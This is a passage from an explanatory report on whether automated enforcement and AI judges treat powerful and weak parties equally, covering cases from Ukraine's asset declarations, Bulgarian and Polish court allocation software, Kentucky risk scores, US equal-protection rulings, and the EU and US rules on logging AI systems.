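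The Party has also discouraged people from investigating corruption without its permission. *China Monitor #3*, from the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), reports that the authorities detained two journalists on 1 February 2026, days after the pair published an exposé implicating a county Party secretary. Censors removed online discussion of the case. Both journalists were out on bail two weeks later.

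The evidence from China suggests that AI helps the leadership enforce rules against its subordinates, some of whom have great power over ordinary people. A resident of Suihua or a contractor in Zhejiang may be treated more fairly as a result. But there is no public evidence that the technology constrains the leaders themselves, and Kam warns that it could centralise power further.

### The judges who had to declare their assets

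Ukraine has tried to apply automated checks to its most powerful officials. Its president, ministers, members of parliament and judges must declare their income and property electronically every year, along with hundreds of thousands of other public officials. The National Agency on Corruption Prevention (NACP) checks the declarations, and the public can read most of them.

On 27 October 2020, the Constitutional Court struck down the core of this system. According to Ukrinform's *Venice Commission’s opinion to be taken into account when preparing judicial reform*, the court annulled the criminal penalty for lying in a declaration, the agency's power to verify declarations and monitor officials' lifestyles, and the provisions for public access. Ukrinform's *Constitutional crisis* reports that 47 members of parliament brought the case. They and the judges had to file declarations themselves.

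The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, criticised the ruling. According to Transparency International Ukraine's *Venice Commission and DGI issue joint opinion on CCU decision*, the commission said that the ruling lacked clear reasoning and a firm basis in international law, and that some judges' unresolved conflict of interest may have tainted it. The commission still told parliament to respect the court's role and carry out the decision. Parliament restored the agency's powers and a criminal penalty in new legislation.

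The next interruption came in 2022, when Ukraine suspended filing and checking for about a year and a half after Russia's full-scale invasion. Ukraine had a defensible reason, since a published declaration could help an enemy find an official's home. But when parliament voted to restore the declarations in September 2023, it also tried to limit public access to them. Transparency International Ukraine urged President Volodymyr Zelensky to veto the restrictions. He did, and the register became public again.

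### Passing the automated check

Until late 2023 the agency had to verify the declarations of all top officials every year. This left more than 99% of declarations without any systematic check, according to Kyiv Post. Under the new approach, announced by NACP (2023), software assesses the risk of every declaration, and staff focus on the riskiest ones, whoever filed them.

The software compares each declaration with state registers and the person's earlier declarations. Declarations with the highest risk scores go to staff for a full verification. Others can go through a separate automated verification, and officials who pass receive a certificate. A pass means the software found no discrepancy above 150 subsistence minimums (roughly $10,000) and no signs of a conflict of interest, unjustified assets or illicit enrichment (NACP, 2026). Of the 607,708 eligible declarations for 2025, 244,659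 passed, or about 40%. An honest official's declaration can fail if it lacks enough information to match a family member to the registers.

NACP's *Cash in 90 currencies of the world, real estate abroad* (2026) acknowledges that the software cannot detect property that an official uses but that does not appear in official registers. A minister whose villa belongs to a foreign company may therefore pass the check, as long as the rest of the declaration agrees with the registers, while a clerk who forgets to declare a flat will probably fail it.

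Herman Halushchenko served as energy minister and then justice minister. According to Transparency International Ukraine, his declarations for 2021 and 2024 passed automated verification. The agency's rules give senior officials priority for a full check unless their declarations have passed the automated one. The organisation argues that this exception is why nobody examined his declarations by hand. It adds that the law does not mention automated verification, and that the rules behind both the risk scores and the automated check are not public.

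Parliament dismissed Halushchenko in November 2025. Interfax-Ukraine reports that investigators detained him in February 2026 as he tried to leave the country, and that the accusations against him include money laundering. The agency began a full check of his declaration on 16 March. Anastasiia Radina, who chairs parliament's anti-corruption committee, had first asked for one on 19 January, according to *NACP launches full verification of Halushchenko’s declaration*. She also pointed out that the agency's website had not shown a check on Andriy Yermak, the president's chief of staff, until after his dismissal.

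NACP disputes this account of its work. It confirmed that it had not fully verified Halushchenko's declarations, but says that passing the automated check does not rule out a full verification if the law provides grounds. The accusation against him does not establish that his declarations were false. But Transparency International Ukraine cites a European Commission report that also found shortcomings in the system, mainly in the automated verification. Черненко (2026) reports in *Експерти МВФ оцінили ефективність української системи декларування активів і надали рекомендації* that in September 2026 experts from the International Monetary Fund recommended a stronger focus on risk.

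The old rule singled out ministers and judges for extra scrutiny, whereas the new one applies the same formula to everybody. The same check is easier for people at the top to pass, even though it sounds more equal, because they have more opportunity to enrich themselves and better means of hiding it. An agency may have to look harder at the powerful to make punishment equally likely for everyone.

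NACP's *Full verification of declarations* (2026) reports that staff fully checked 354 declarations in the first five months of 2026 and found violations in 351. In 213 of them, the false information was serious enough to suggest a crime or an administrative offence. This shows that the risk scores pick out dishonest or careless declarations well. It also suggests that the agency could check many more declarations, including ones with lower risk scores, and still find violations. But it completed only 970 full checks in 2025, about one for every 650 declarations that officials file in a year.

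Some of those checks have covered people with power. Staff of military recruitment centres, for example, help decide which Ukrainians go to war. Komersant's *Enrichment in the Shadow of Mobilization* reports that the agency has fully checked 36 of their declarations since 2024, and that it selected all of them because they had failed the automated screening. In October 2026 the agency announced that Ukraine's anti-corruption court had convicted a former head of the state medicines regulator for a false declaration.

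Who must file declarations is still in dispute. The Ukrainian television channel 5 канал reports in *Декларації для радників Банкової та захист НАБУ* (2026) that in October the European Commission asked Ukraine to require declarations from the advisers of top politicians and the heads of all state companies. Members of the armed forces and security services have wartime exemptions. УНН's *Зеленский предлагает вернуть декларирование для силовиков в тылу* (2026) reports that Zelensky has proposed ending them for personnel not at the front.

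### Who could switch it off

| System | Sponsor | Whom it reached | Who could stop or weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution monitors | China's central government | City officials | Central government |
| Diplomats' licence plates | New York City, with the State Department's permission | Foreign diplomats | State Department |
| Zero Trust | Chinese Academy of Sciences and Party discipline bodies | Mostly officials in poor, remote areas | Local governments |
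| AI checks on tenders | Chinese national agencies and local anti-corruption bodies | A minor official, in the best-documented case | The Party's leadership |
| Ukraine's declarations | Parliament and the NACP | Officials of many ranks, though often after they left office | Parliament, the Constitutional Court and the NACP |

Support from national institutions did not protect Zero Trust, because it ran inside local governments and some of them turned it off. A mayor could not do the same to the pollution monitors, because the instruments sent their readings out of the city immediately. He could still try to distort the readings as they were taken, and Chinese media have reported officials spraying water in front of a monitor, but he could no longer edit them afterward.

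In the Chinese and American cases, the system never bound its sponsor. Enforcement reached only as high as the level just below whoever controlled it, which is why Chinese officials could punish the city cadres behind Zhengzhou's red codes. Rivals at the top might want a neutral enforcer over one another, but none of these systems came from a bargain between rivals.

Ukraine comes closest to an exception, since the law covers the same politicians and judges who have the power to weaken it. They have used that power repeatedly, and the system has recovered each time. It has probably recovered partly because Ukraine depends on foreign lenders and wants to join the European Union, and both the lenders and the EU have pressed for stronger checks. A country with no such need might not have restored the declarations after 2020.

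Detection by outsiders also mattered. China's central government began automating its monitors after a foreign embassy published readings that the government could not censor at the source. In Ukraine, journalists can search the public register for a minister's flats and cars whether or not the software has passed the declaration. In November 2026 the agency added a tool, developed with the media, for comparing declarations, according to Закон і Бізнес's *Декларації посадовців тепер можна порівнювати між собою в реєстрі НАЗК* (2026).

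## Do automated courts treat strong and weak parties alike?

After a powerful offender is caught, a court often still has to decide the case. Gilded Age companies sometimes won by corrupting the judge. In 1974 the American legal scholar Marc Galanter argued that large organisations would tend to win even if every judge were honest. Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer, in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, call his essay perhaps the most influential article on law and society. If Galanter was right, replacing a biased judge with an impartial machine would remove only part of the inequality.

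### One-shotters and repeat players

*Afterword*, Galanter's later restatement of the argument, sorts parties by how often they use the courts. One-shotters, such as a divorcing spouse or an injured pedestrian, rarely use them. Repeat players, such as an insurer or a tax agency, fight many similar cases.

A repeat player can write its contracts with future lawsuits in mind and spread the cost of specialist lawyers over hundreds of cases. It knows the court staff, and its opponents take its threats to go to trial seriously because it will need a tough reputation in the next case. These advantages help it even when the judge is impartial, because judges generally rule on the evidence and arguments the parties bring.

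Repeat players can also choose which cases reach a judge. Suppose 100 customers each claim $20,000 from an insurer over the same ambiguous clause, and the first ruling will settle its meaning for everyone still claiming. The customer with the strongest case has a 60% chance of winning. A trial is worth $12,000 on average to that customer, but its expected cost to the insurer is 0.6 × 100 × $20,000 = $1.2 million. So the insurer pays this customer the full $20,000 and goes to trial against someone with a 20% chance of winning. Its expected cost, including that payment but not legal fees, falls to about $416,000. Even if the judge decides the case perfectly, the other customers will probably lose.

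The results of real cases fit the theory. *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* (2024) summarises earlier American research, which found that governments generally did better in court than businesses, and businesses better than individuals. Governments may do better because they can drop their weak cases, but Galanter counts this ability to choose as part of their advantage.

Frequent use of the courts is only a rough guide to power. *Why the "haves" come out ahead*, a summary from the British legal information service Advicenow, notes that Galanter treats one-shotters, who rarely go to court, as approximately the "have-nots". But a shoplifter with twenty arrests goes to court often and gains little from the experience. A billionaire who divorces once can hire lawyers who handle divorces every week.

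### Cheap legal help for both sides

AI could help one-shotters most in cases they now lose without responding. The Pew Charitable Trusts, an American research organisation, reported in 2020 that fewer than 10% of people sued over consumer debts had a lawyer, while nearly all the companies suing them did. Where data existed, more than 70% of these lawsuits ended in a default judgment, usually because the defendant never responded. A chatbot could explain the court papers and draft a reply that requires the company to prove that the debt exists.

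NBC News reported in 2025 that Lynn White, a California tenant, used ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity to fight an eviction. White got the eviction notice overturned and avoided more than $70,000 in penalties and overdue rent. One success is weak evidence of how often AI helps, since people who lose rarely make the news.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented, such as citations to cases that do not exist. It grew to several hundred decisions in 2025, and in a large share of them a person without a lawyer had filed the material. The database cannot show whether AI leaves such people worse off overall, because nobody records the filings in which it worked well. But a self-represented litigant who files a false citation can be fined or lose the judge's trust, while a large firm can pay someone to check every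 reference.

Repeat players such as debt collectors can use the same tools. If filing costs $200, a collector has no reason to sue over a $150 debt. If software cuts the cost to $20, suing becomes worthwhile even if the collector recovers the money in only one case out of five. As with Robodebt, lower costs could lead to claims against many people whom nobody previously bothered to pursue. Some would use AI to defend themselves, but those who ignored the notice would lose by default.

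Large litigants also have better data. An insurer knows what it paid in every confidential settlement, so it can train software to spot the dangerous claim in the example above. The customer's chatbot may draw only on published judgments, which leave out the cases the insurer settled to avoid a ruling.

One-shotters could close some of this gap by working together. A tenants' union could pool its members' settlements and use AI to find the strongest case to bring first, as a repeat player would. It could also ask the tenant in that case to refuse a generous offer from the landlord, though a family that needs the money might understandably accept.

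### Experiments with an AI judge

Galanter's argument assumes a neutral judge. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested whether an AI judge would be neutral. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment.

The case was a simulated appeal by a defendant whom an international court had convicted of war crimes. The experimenters made four versions by varying whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically or unsympathetically and whether the conviction was consistent with precedent. The sympathetic details had no legal relevance, so a judge who followed the law strictly would respond only to the precedent.

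In Posner and Saran's experiment, GPT-4o followed the precedent and was not noticeably affected by sympathy for the defendant. The human judges were much more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant, and the precedent made little difference to their decisions, although their written reasons discussed the law and not the defendant's character. Posner and Saran tried and failed to prompt GPT-4o to decide more like the judges.

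Only about eight of the 31 judges saw each of the four versions, so the human result is uncertain. A later experiment gave 61 federal judges a case about a car accident and found no evidence that sympathy for a party influenced them. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave that case to a newer model, GPT-5, which reached the legally correct result every time, compared with 52% of the time for the judges. The models' clearest advantage in these experiments is therefore that they apply the law consistently. It is less clear that human judges generally favor sympathetic parties.

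Consistency could help a weak party whose case is legally sound but whom judges tend to dislike. It could also help repeat players, who have spent years settling the cases that might have produced precedents against them. The remaining precedents tend to favor these players, so they benefit when a judge follows precedent more faithfully.

University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* quotes the newspaper's view that the judges' response to sympathy might be either fallibility or superior wisdom. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) lean towards wisdom and think AI should support human judges, not try to reproduce everything they do. Sympathy's effect on equality before the law depends on who receives it. A judge who bends a harsh rule for a desperate tenant may reduce an inequality the rule created,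 but a judge can also feel sympathy for a banker who attended the same university as the judge.

### Does the defendant's wealth matter?

Neither experiment varied how rich or important a party was. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) comes closer. It changed one detail at a time in the facts of Chinese criminal cases, such as the defendant's occupation or wealth, to see whether a language model would recommend a different sentence. It tested 16 models on 177,100 case descriptions, using 65 kinds of detail about the people involved and the court's procedure.

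The models were often inconsistent, and many showed systematic bias. Details about people's backgrounds tended to produce more bias than details about procedure. Larger and newer models were not significantly fairer. Models whose recommendations were closer to the real sentences tended to be more biased, perhaps because they had learned the courts' own sentencing patterns.

These results seem to contradict Posner and Saran's, possibly because the tasks were different. An appeal with a clear precedent has a right answer, and the model chooses only between upholding and reversing. In sentencing, the model picks a number of months within a range, which leaves more room for an irrelevant detail to affect the result. If this explanation is correct, AI judges would treat rich and poor more equally in cases decided by clear rules than in cases that require judgment. Neither set of experiments used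 real parties, who would also differ in the quality of their evidence and arguments.

### Practising on the judge

An AI judge would also give repeat players a new way to learn how a court is likely to rule. Lawyers already study individual judges, but they cannot ask a judge to rule on twenty drafts of the same argument before the trial. They could do this with an AI judge if they can run the same model as the court.

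Suppose that the model's ruling depends slightly on how a party words its case, so that each draft's chance of winning is between 40% and 60%, with every value equally likely. A person who writes a single draft wins 50% of the time on average. A firm that writes 19 drafts, runs each one through the model many times and submits the best wins about 59% of the time. The model does not favor the firm, since anyone else who submitted the same draft would have the same chance of winning.

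Giving everybody access to the court's model would reduce this advantage, since a tenant with a free account could test drafts too. Keeping the model secret would stop outsiders from testing drafts on it, but also from checking it for bias. Equality would suffer most if the model's maker kept it secret from the public but licensed it to large law firms.

*Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) argues that private interests shape language models, which makes them unreliable guides to what the words of a statute mean. The companies that make these models are also repeat players, with copyright and privacy lawsuits in many courts. A judge who asked a company's model to interpret a law in a case against that company would be relying on a product made by one of the parties.

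### When judges overrule the score

Most courts that use software leave the final decision to a person, so the software's effect on equality depends partly on when judges ignore it. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner does not expect AI to replace human judges soon.

Kentucky has scored defendants' risk before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. The score estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime if released. In June 2011 the state began recommending that judges release defendants with low and moderate scores without requiring money bail. Judges could override the recommendation if they gave a reason.

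Judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation, but it rose by only four, from 63% to 67%.

Judges also overrode the software's recommendations unequally. In 2019 the economist Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to depart from the recommendation when a moderate-risk defendant was Black than when a similar moderate-risk defendant was white. Megan Stevenson, who has also studied Kentucky's reform, told The Intercept (2020) that judges had interpreted moderate risk as low risk for white defendants but as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants.

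This evidence concerns race, and it doesn't show that judges favour powerful defendants by the same amount. Judges might even be harsher with a famous defendant, because releasing a celebrity who then flees would make the news. But inequality probably arises in the same way for powerful defendants. A judge has to decide what "moderate risk" means for each person, and may interpret it more leniently for someone they respect.

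Whenever Kentucky's judges overrode a recommendation in favour of money bail, they also made release depend on a defendant's savings, which had played no part in the recommendation. If a judge sets bail at $5,000, a defendant with savings can pay and go home, while a poorer one with the same score may stay in jail.

Removing the override would not solve the problem, because the score is also flawed. The Intercept reports that Kentucky's assessment treated people without a permanent address as high risk. Shameka Parrish-Wright, who managed a bail charity's work in the state, said its homeless clients returned to court when the charity helped them. A judge who knew about that help had a good reason to overrule the score.

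Recommendations can also affect a judge's willingness to take risks. In a later paper, Albright compares cases just above and below the cut-off for a lenient recommendation, before and after June 2011. Both groups already had scores, so the comparison separates the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prediction. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake, because the judge can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime. That protection might also help a judge who is afraid to rule against a minister, but it could equally protect a judge who wants to favour the minister, if the software happens to recommend a favourable ruling.

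### Choosing the judge in Bulgaria

Judges differ, so a party that can choose its judge may not need to influence anyone's ruling. Many courts assign cases at random so that parties can't choose. Suppose one judge out of ten is friendly to a certain businessman. A fair draw gives him that judge 10% of the time. If an ally in the court office can quietly cancel the result and redraw, for up to five draws in all, his chance rises to 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). Each draw is still random, so inspecting the random number generator would not reveal the redraws.

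Bulgaria has struggled for years to assign court cases to judges at random. In 2014 Corporate Commercial Bank, one of the country's largest, collapsed, and its insolvency case went to the Sofia City Court. People questioned how the court had picked the judge, so the Supreme Judicial Council, which oversees the courts, investigated. BTA's *Check Finds Failure in Court Case Random Distribution System* reports that the council found failures in the allocation system. The court said that internet problems had stopped it from sending the council the record of the first draw, but the council found no evidence of that.

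Other inspections raised similar concerns. BILI's *Unauthorized Intervention in the Random Case Assignment Software is Possible* describes visits by a Bulgarian legal reform group to the country's two supreme courts and the Sofia City Court. BTA's *Judges Association Wants Case Allocation Software Replaced Immediately* reports that the largest organisation of judges demanded that the council replace the software, called Law Choice, and explain the irregularities in Sofia.

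The clearest sign of a problem came from the selection of jurors. The investigative website Bivol found that one juror had received 24 of 27 cases heard by a senior judge at the Sofia City Court, and it calculated the odds against this as a number about fifty digits long. The exact figure depends on how many jurors were available. But even with only ten jurors and two drawn for each case, a given juror would have about a one in 40 trillion chance of being drawn at least 24 times. Bivol says a report by the council confirmed its evidence.

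Odds like these almost rule out a fair draw, but they do not show who interfered or why. A clerk might have kept calling a reliable juror who lived nearby, or a judge might have wanted a juror who always agreed.

Bulgaria later moved to a centralised system. In April 2020 the Bulgarian Prosecutor's Office (2020) announced an investigation after an audit found serious security flaws in it. Centralisation had allowed a user with access to one court to allocate cases to another, but it had also produced logs that recorded suspicious activity from several internet addresses, apparently aimed at manipulating the system.

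The software also could not control how officials used it. BTA's *Justice Ministry Finds Disparate Practice in Random Case Allocation* reports that the ministry later found judicial authorities following different procedures, some of which went beyond the rules.

### Poland's secret lottery

Poland's dispute is mainly about whether anyone can check the random draw that assigns judges to cases. Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog Polska's *Mysterious random judge allocation algorithm* explains that Polish courts used to assign criminal cases in the order they arrived, using a list of judges that the parties could see. In the most serious cases, the prosecutor or the defence could ask for a draw and attend it. A law that took effect in August 2017 replaced this with the Random Case Allocation System, known as SLPS. The Ministry of Justice developed the software, and the minister sets its rules by regulation.

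The watchdog group asked for the source code and the ministry refused. In December 2018 an administrative court in Warsaw agreed with the ministry. It considered the code a technical tool that contained no information about public matters, and it feared that outsiders could use the code to interfere with the draw. The court thought checking such tools was a job for professional bodies such as the state audit office.

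Mazur's *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as Public Information* quotes that office's conclusion that, because of the system's deficiencies, the project had not achieved its aim of random and even allocation by the end of the audit. Mazur also reports that, in a separate case, Poland's top administrative court held that the sequence of steps leading to a judge's selection could be public information, even if a computer carried them out. The court did not decide whether the ministry had to release the source code.

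For *Digitalising Justice*, a report prepared for the EU's fundamental rights agency, Wachowiec and Kalisz (2025) interviewed people who use or study the system. Judges generally thought it was fairer than manual allocation because it left less to human discretion. But an IT expert called a single draw "completely unverifiable, unauditable", and a developer warned that someone could exploit errors in data that staff enter by hand. The system also worked poorly in small courts. One judge's division received about 100 cases a year, but a trainer had said the software would start to even out workloads at around 500.

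A judge in Warsaw took the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice. EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz* describes how a court committee released a judge from cases already assigned to her and software then drew a replacement. According to the referring court, the committee had no proper grounds for releasing her. The commentary argues that a random draw after an improper removal makes the result look like chance, even though the interference happened one step earlier. The Court of Justice's adviser, Advocate General Dean Spielmann, took a similar view in March 2026. He accepted random allocation with safeguards, but objected to laws that let a committee take cases away without stated criteria or reasons.

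On 15 October 2026 the Court of Justice accepted the replacement as an independent and impartial tribunal. According to Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026), the ruling concerned a judge released at the judge's own request, and it applies even if that judge cannot challenge the reassignment. The court also said that the system should follow transparent rules that exclude arbitrary use and unauthorised interference. Such rules do not necessarily let the parties check the draw themselves.

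The Moje Państwo Foundation, a Polish group that campaigns for open government, asked the engineer Jan Żankowski to review 46 pages that the ministry published about the algorithm. He concluded that, besides the source code, the public would need the inputs, such as the list of judges and their share of cases, and a source of randomness that nobody in the ministry controls, such as the national lottery.

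In a simple version, the court publishes a numbered list of seven judges on Monday and announces that it will use the sum of Tuesday's lottery numbers to choose one. If the numbers add up to 143, dividing by seven leaves a remainder of three, so judge number three gets the case. Anybody can repeat the calculation, and an official who wanted a different judge would have to rig the national lottery or change a list that people had already seen.

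The government has since reduced what the draw decides. In October 2025 the justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, said that judges had nicknamed the system "ziobrolotek", after the lottery and his predecessor Zbigniew Ziobro. According to 300Polityka's *Żurek* (2025), they did so because one person in the ministry could determine who received which case. Żurek attributed this claim to IT specialists and gave no example of a steered case. Under his new rules, software picks only the reporting judge on a panel of three, and the head of each court department chooses the other two by a procedure that the court's president sets.

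Brussels Signal's *In Tusk's Poland, justice isn't blind* (2025), an opinion piece hostile to the government, objects that court presidents loyal to the government can now hand-pick panels in political cases. It offers no more proof than Żurek did that anyone actually steered cases. But its complaint about the new rules does not depend on what the software's hidden code does, because the two hand-picked judges on a panel of three can outvote the one the software drew.

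## How can unequal automated enforcement be proved and corrected?

Polish litigants who suspect that somebody rigged the draw that assigned their judge cannot repeat the draw to check. People who suspect unequal enforcement usually have a similar problem. To show that the police favour ministers, a driver with a speeding ticket has to find ministers who drove just as fast and got nothing, but there may be no record of their speeding because nobody charged them. Two US Supreme Court decisions, 110 years apart, suggest that proving unequal enforcement depends heavily on whether the authorities keep records of the people they spare.

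### The laundries of San Francisco

From 1880, anyone running a laundry in a wooden building in San Francisco needed the consent of the city's board of supervisors. The city had about 320 laundries, of which about 240 belonged to Chinese owners. About 310 of the laundries were wooden, as were nine-tenths of the city's houses. Yick Wo had run a laundry in the same building for 22 years, and both the fire wardens and the health officer had approved it. When the supervisors refused him consent in 1885, he kept the laundry open, and a police judge fined him $10, with a day in jail for each dollar he did not pay.

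The ordinance did not mention race, but the supervisors had turned down Yick Wo and 200 other Chinese applicants while approving all but one of the non-Chinese applicants. More than 150 Chinese owners had been arrested, while about eighty non-Chinese owners worked undisturbed. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the U.S. Supreme Court ordered Yick Wo's release. It held that a law that is fair on its face still denies people equal protection if officials apply it "with an evil eye and an unequal hand". According to *Yick Wo v. Hopkins (1886)*, a short summary of the case by the American Institute in Taiwan, the Court had never before inferred discrimination from data about how officials applied a law.

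Yick Wo had two advantages that most people challenging unequal enforcement lack. Everyone who wanted a wooden laundry had to apply, so the same records covered both the owners the supervisors favoured and those they refused. The authorities also admitted the figures, so he did not have to force them to disclose their records.

### Twenty-four drug cases

People don't apply to avoid prosecution, so there is no pool of applicants to compare with the people charged. In 1992, federal prosecutors in California charged Armstrong and several others with conspiring to sell crack cocaine and with firearms offences. The defendants, who were Black, argued that prosecutors had singled them out because of their race. Their main evidence was a list showing that the defendant was Black in all 24 comparable drug cases that the local public defender's office had closed in 1991.

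The trial judge ordered the government to list its similar cases from the previous three years, give the race of each defendant and explain how it had chosen them. The government refused, and the judge dismissed the charges.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that outcome in *United States v. Armstrong* (1996). To win a claim of selective prosecution, a defendant must show that the policy had a discriminatory effect and a discriminatory purpose. The defendant cannot even see the government's files without first credibly showing that prosecutors could have charged similar people of another race and did not. The list of 24 cases included no such people. The Court reasoned that searching the files would take up prosecutors' time and might reveal their strategy. It also thought the defendants could have found the evidence themselves, for example by finding people of other races whom federal officers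 knew about but left to the state courts.

This rule is close to circular, because the best evidence about who escaped prosecution is usually in the files that the defendant wants to see. The U.S. Supreme Court also rejected the lower court's presumption that people of all races commit all types of crime, noting that more than 90% of the people sentenced for crack trafficking in 1994 were Black. But that figure counts only people whom prosecutors had charged, so it cannot show whom they passed over. In 2002 the Court applied the same test in a death penalty case and reversed another disclosure order.

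A claim that enforcement favors the powerful would be even harder to win, because American constitutional law gives special protection against discrimination by race but generally not by wealth. A defendant who proved that officials spared rich offenders might still lose.

### What a machine can write down

Automated detection could give ordinary enforcement the kind of records that San Francisco had for its permits. A camera that photographs every speeding car records both the drivers whom the police fine and those they don't. If the system also logs each exemption and override, someone can identify people who did the same thing but were treated differently, which Armstrong's lawyers could not do. Purpose would remain harder to prove. Even if officials had to enter a reason for every override, they could easily enter a false one, such as "data error".

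Agencies also have to keep the logs. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* sets out which ones US agencies should keep. If an agency captures an audit trail (a log of users' queries and the results) and uses it for official business such as an investigation, the trail is likely to be a federal record. But some products let users switch the audit trail off. A trail that an employee keeps only for convenience is probably a personal file, as long as the employee doesn't circulate it or use it to make a decision. So an official who asked a chatbot for reasons to audit a critic, and then relied on the answer, would probably have created a record. But that official may be the only person who knows whether the answer influenced the decision.

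A log can also be incomplete by design. If the software skips a minister's number plate before measuring speed, it leaves no record to compare with those of other drivers. The camera could instead measure the minister's speed and then apply the exemption, which would leave a record. Recording exempt people is risky, because the list may include undercover officers whose movements should stay secret. An agency could limit the risk by letting only the auditor see these records and deleting them after the next audit.

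### An invented audit

Suppose a city uses software to search aerial photographs for house extensions built without permission, and officials review each finding before fining anyone. An auditor takes a year's log and separates owners connected to the city government, such as councillors, senior officials and large donors, from everyone else.

| Invented figures | Other owners detected | Other owners fined | Connected owners detected | Connected owners fined |
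|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large extensions | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| Small extensions | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 60 | 18 (30%) |
| All | 2,000 | 1,400 (70%) | 100 | 42 (42%) |

Part of the overall gap of 28 percentage points may reflect extension size rather than favoritism, because connected owners built more small extensions, which officials fine less often. If officials had fined connected owners at the same rates as other owners with extensions of the same size, they would have issued 40 × 0.9 + 60 × 0.5 = 66 fines. Size therefore explains four points of the gap and leaves 24. The probability of such a large shortfall arising by chance is less than one in a million.

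This is good evidence of unequal treatment, but not yet of favouritism. Connected owners may hire better lawyers, or their extensions may differ in ways the log does not record. The auditor would next read the files on the 58 connected owners who escaped a fine, and a sample of files on other owners who also escaped one, to see who made each decision and why.

Now suppose that the city has never photographed a gated suburb of 400 houses. Connected owners live in all of them, and 200 have illegal extensions. None of these houses appears in the log. If the city reformed its reviews and fined 66 of the 100 connected owners it had detected, the same audit would find no unexplained gap. But the connected group has 300 violators, not 100, so only 22% of them would pay a fine, compared with 70% of other owners. (This assumes that the software covers every other neighbourhood and catches every illegal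 extension it photographs.)

Analyzing the log would not reveal the missing suburb, so the auditor would have to compare the flight map with the property register and then send surveyors to a random sample of the houses that the city never photographed. If they visited 50 and found 25 illegal extensions, the auditor could estimate that the suburb had about 200. Elzayn and colleagues used the IRS's random audits in a similar way, to find unpaid tax that the usual software would have missed.

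### What European law requires

Agencies might not keep such logs unless a law requires them to. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires logs for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems include software that helps police evaluate evidence or assess whether someone will reoffend, and software that helps judges research the law or apply it to the facts.

The Act requires the makers of a high-risk system to check its data for bias, document how it works and design it to log events automatically. A police force or court that uses the system must generally keep the logs for at least six months, assign trained people to oversee it and assess its effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Someone affected by a resulting decision can ask for an explanation of the part the system played. The Act also bans some practices, such as predicting that a person will commit a crime solely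 from a profile or personality traits.

The Act's exceptions matter for equality. It does not cover systems that governments use only for national security or defence. Police register their high-risk systems in a non-public section of the EU's database. Police generally may not use live facial recognition in public places, but they may use it to find missing people, prevent terrorist attacks or locate suspects in certain serious crimes.

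The Act's preamble also says that software for tax authorities' administrative work does not count as a law-enforcement system. However, software used to decide whether to reclaim a welfare benefit is high-risk. Benefit claimants get protections that taxpayers may not, and the public may learn less about who is passed over when tax authorities use software.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk police and court systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Union explained that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would check compliance. The bans on predictive profiling and live facial recognition have applied since February 2025.

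The new rules will not apply to systems already in use by December 2027 until their designs change significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Cooley, a law firm, lists 2030 as the deadline for public authorities in general, but the regulation allows the extra time only for systems already in use by December 2027. A police force that adopts a new high-risk system in 2028 will get no extra time.

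The amendments could also make audits easier. An organisation that uses an AI system may now process sensitive data, such as race or political opinions, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A police force could use this power to check whether its software flags opposition supporters more often, but the amendment does not require this check. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also get documents about a system through the national authority that supervises the system.

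### What American federal rules require

The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) sets the US government's main rules for its own use of AI. Its strictest requirements cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Many law-enforcement uses count as high-impact by default, including identifying suspects, forecasting crime and informing decisions about bail or sentencing. Tax audits are not listed, though the general definition may cover them.

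Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. The agency must then monitor the results and, where appropriate, give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system.

The memorandum covers the federal executive branch, not courts or state and local police. It excludes national security systems, and its minimum practices do not bind intelligence agencies. It also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so an American version of Robodebt's income averaging would probably fall outside it. Because the memorandum creates no rights for the public, a defendant could not use it to demand an agency's logs.

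Compliance has been uneven. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, and several did not reply. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended any use that did not meet the requirements. The State Department listed no appeal process for two high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy reclassified some systems as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. Those changes may have been correct, since the systems included a records management system and Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security, which do much of the federal government's law enforcement, had not published an update.

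### Opening the code

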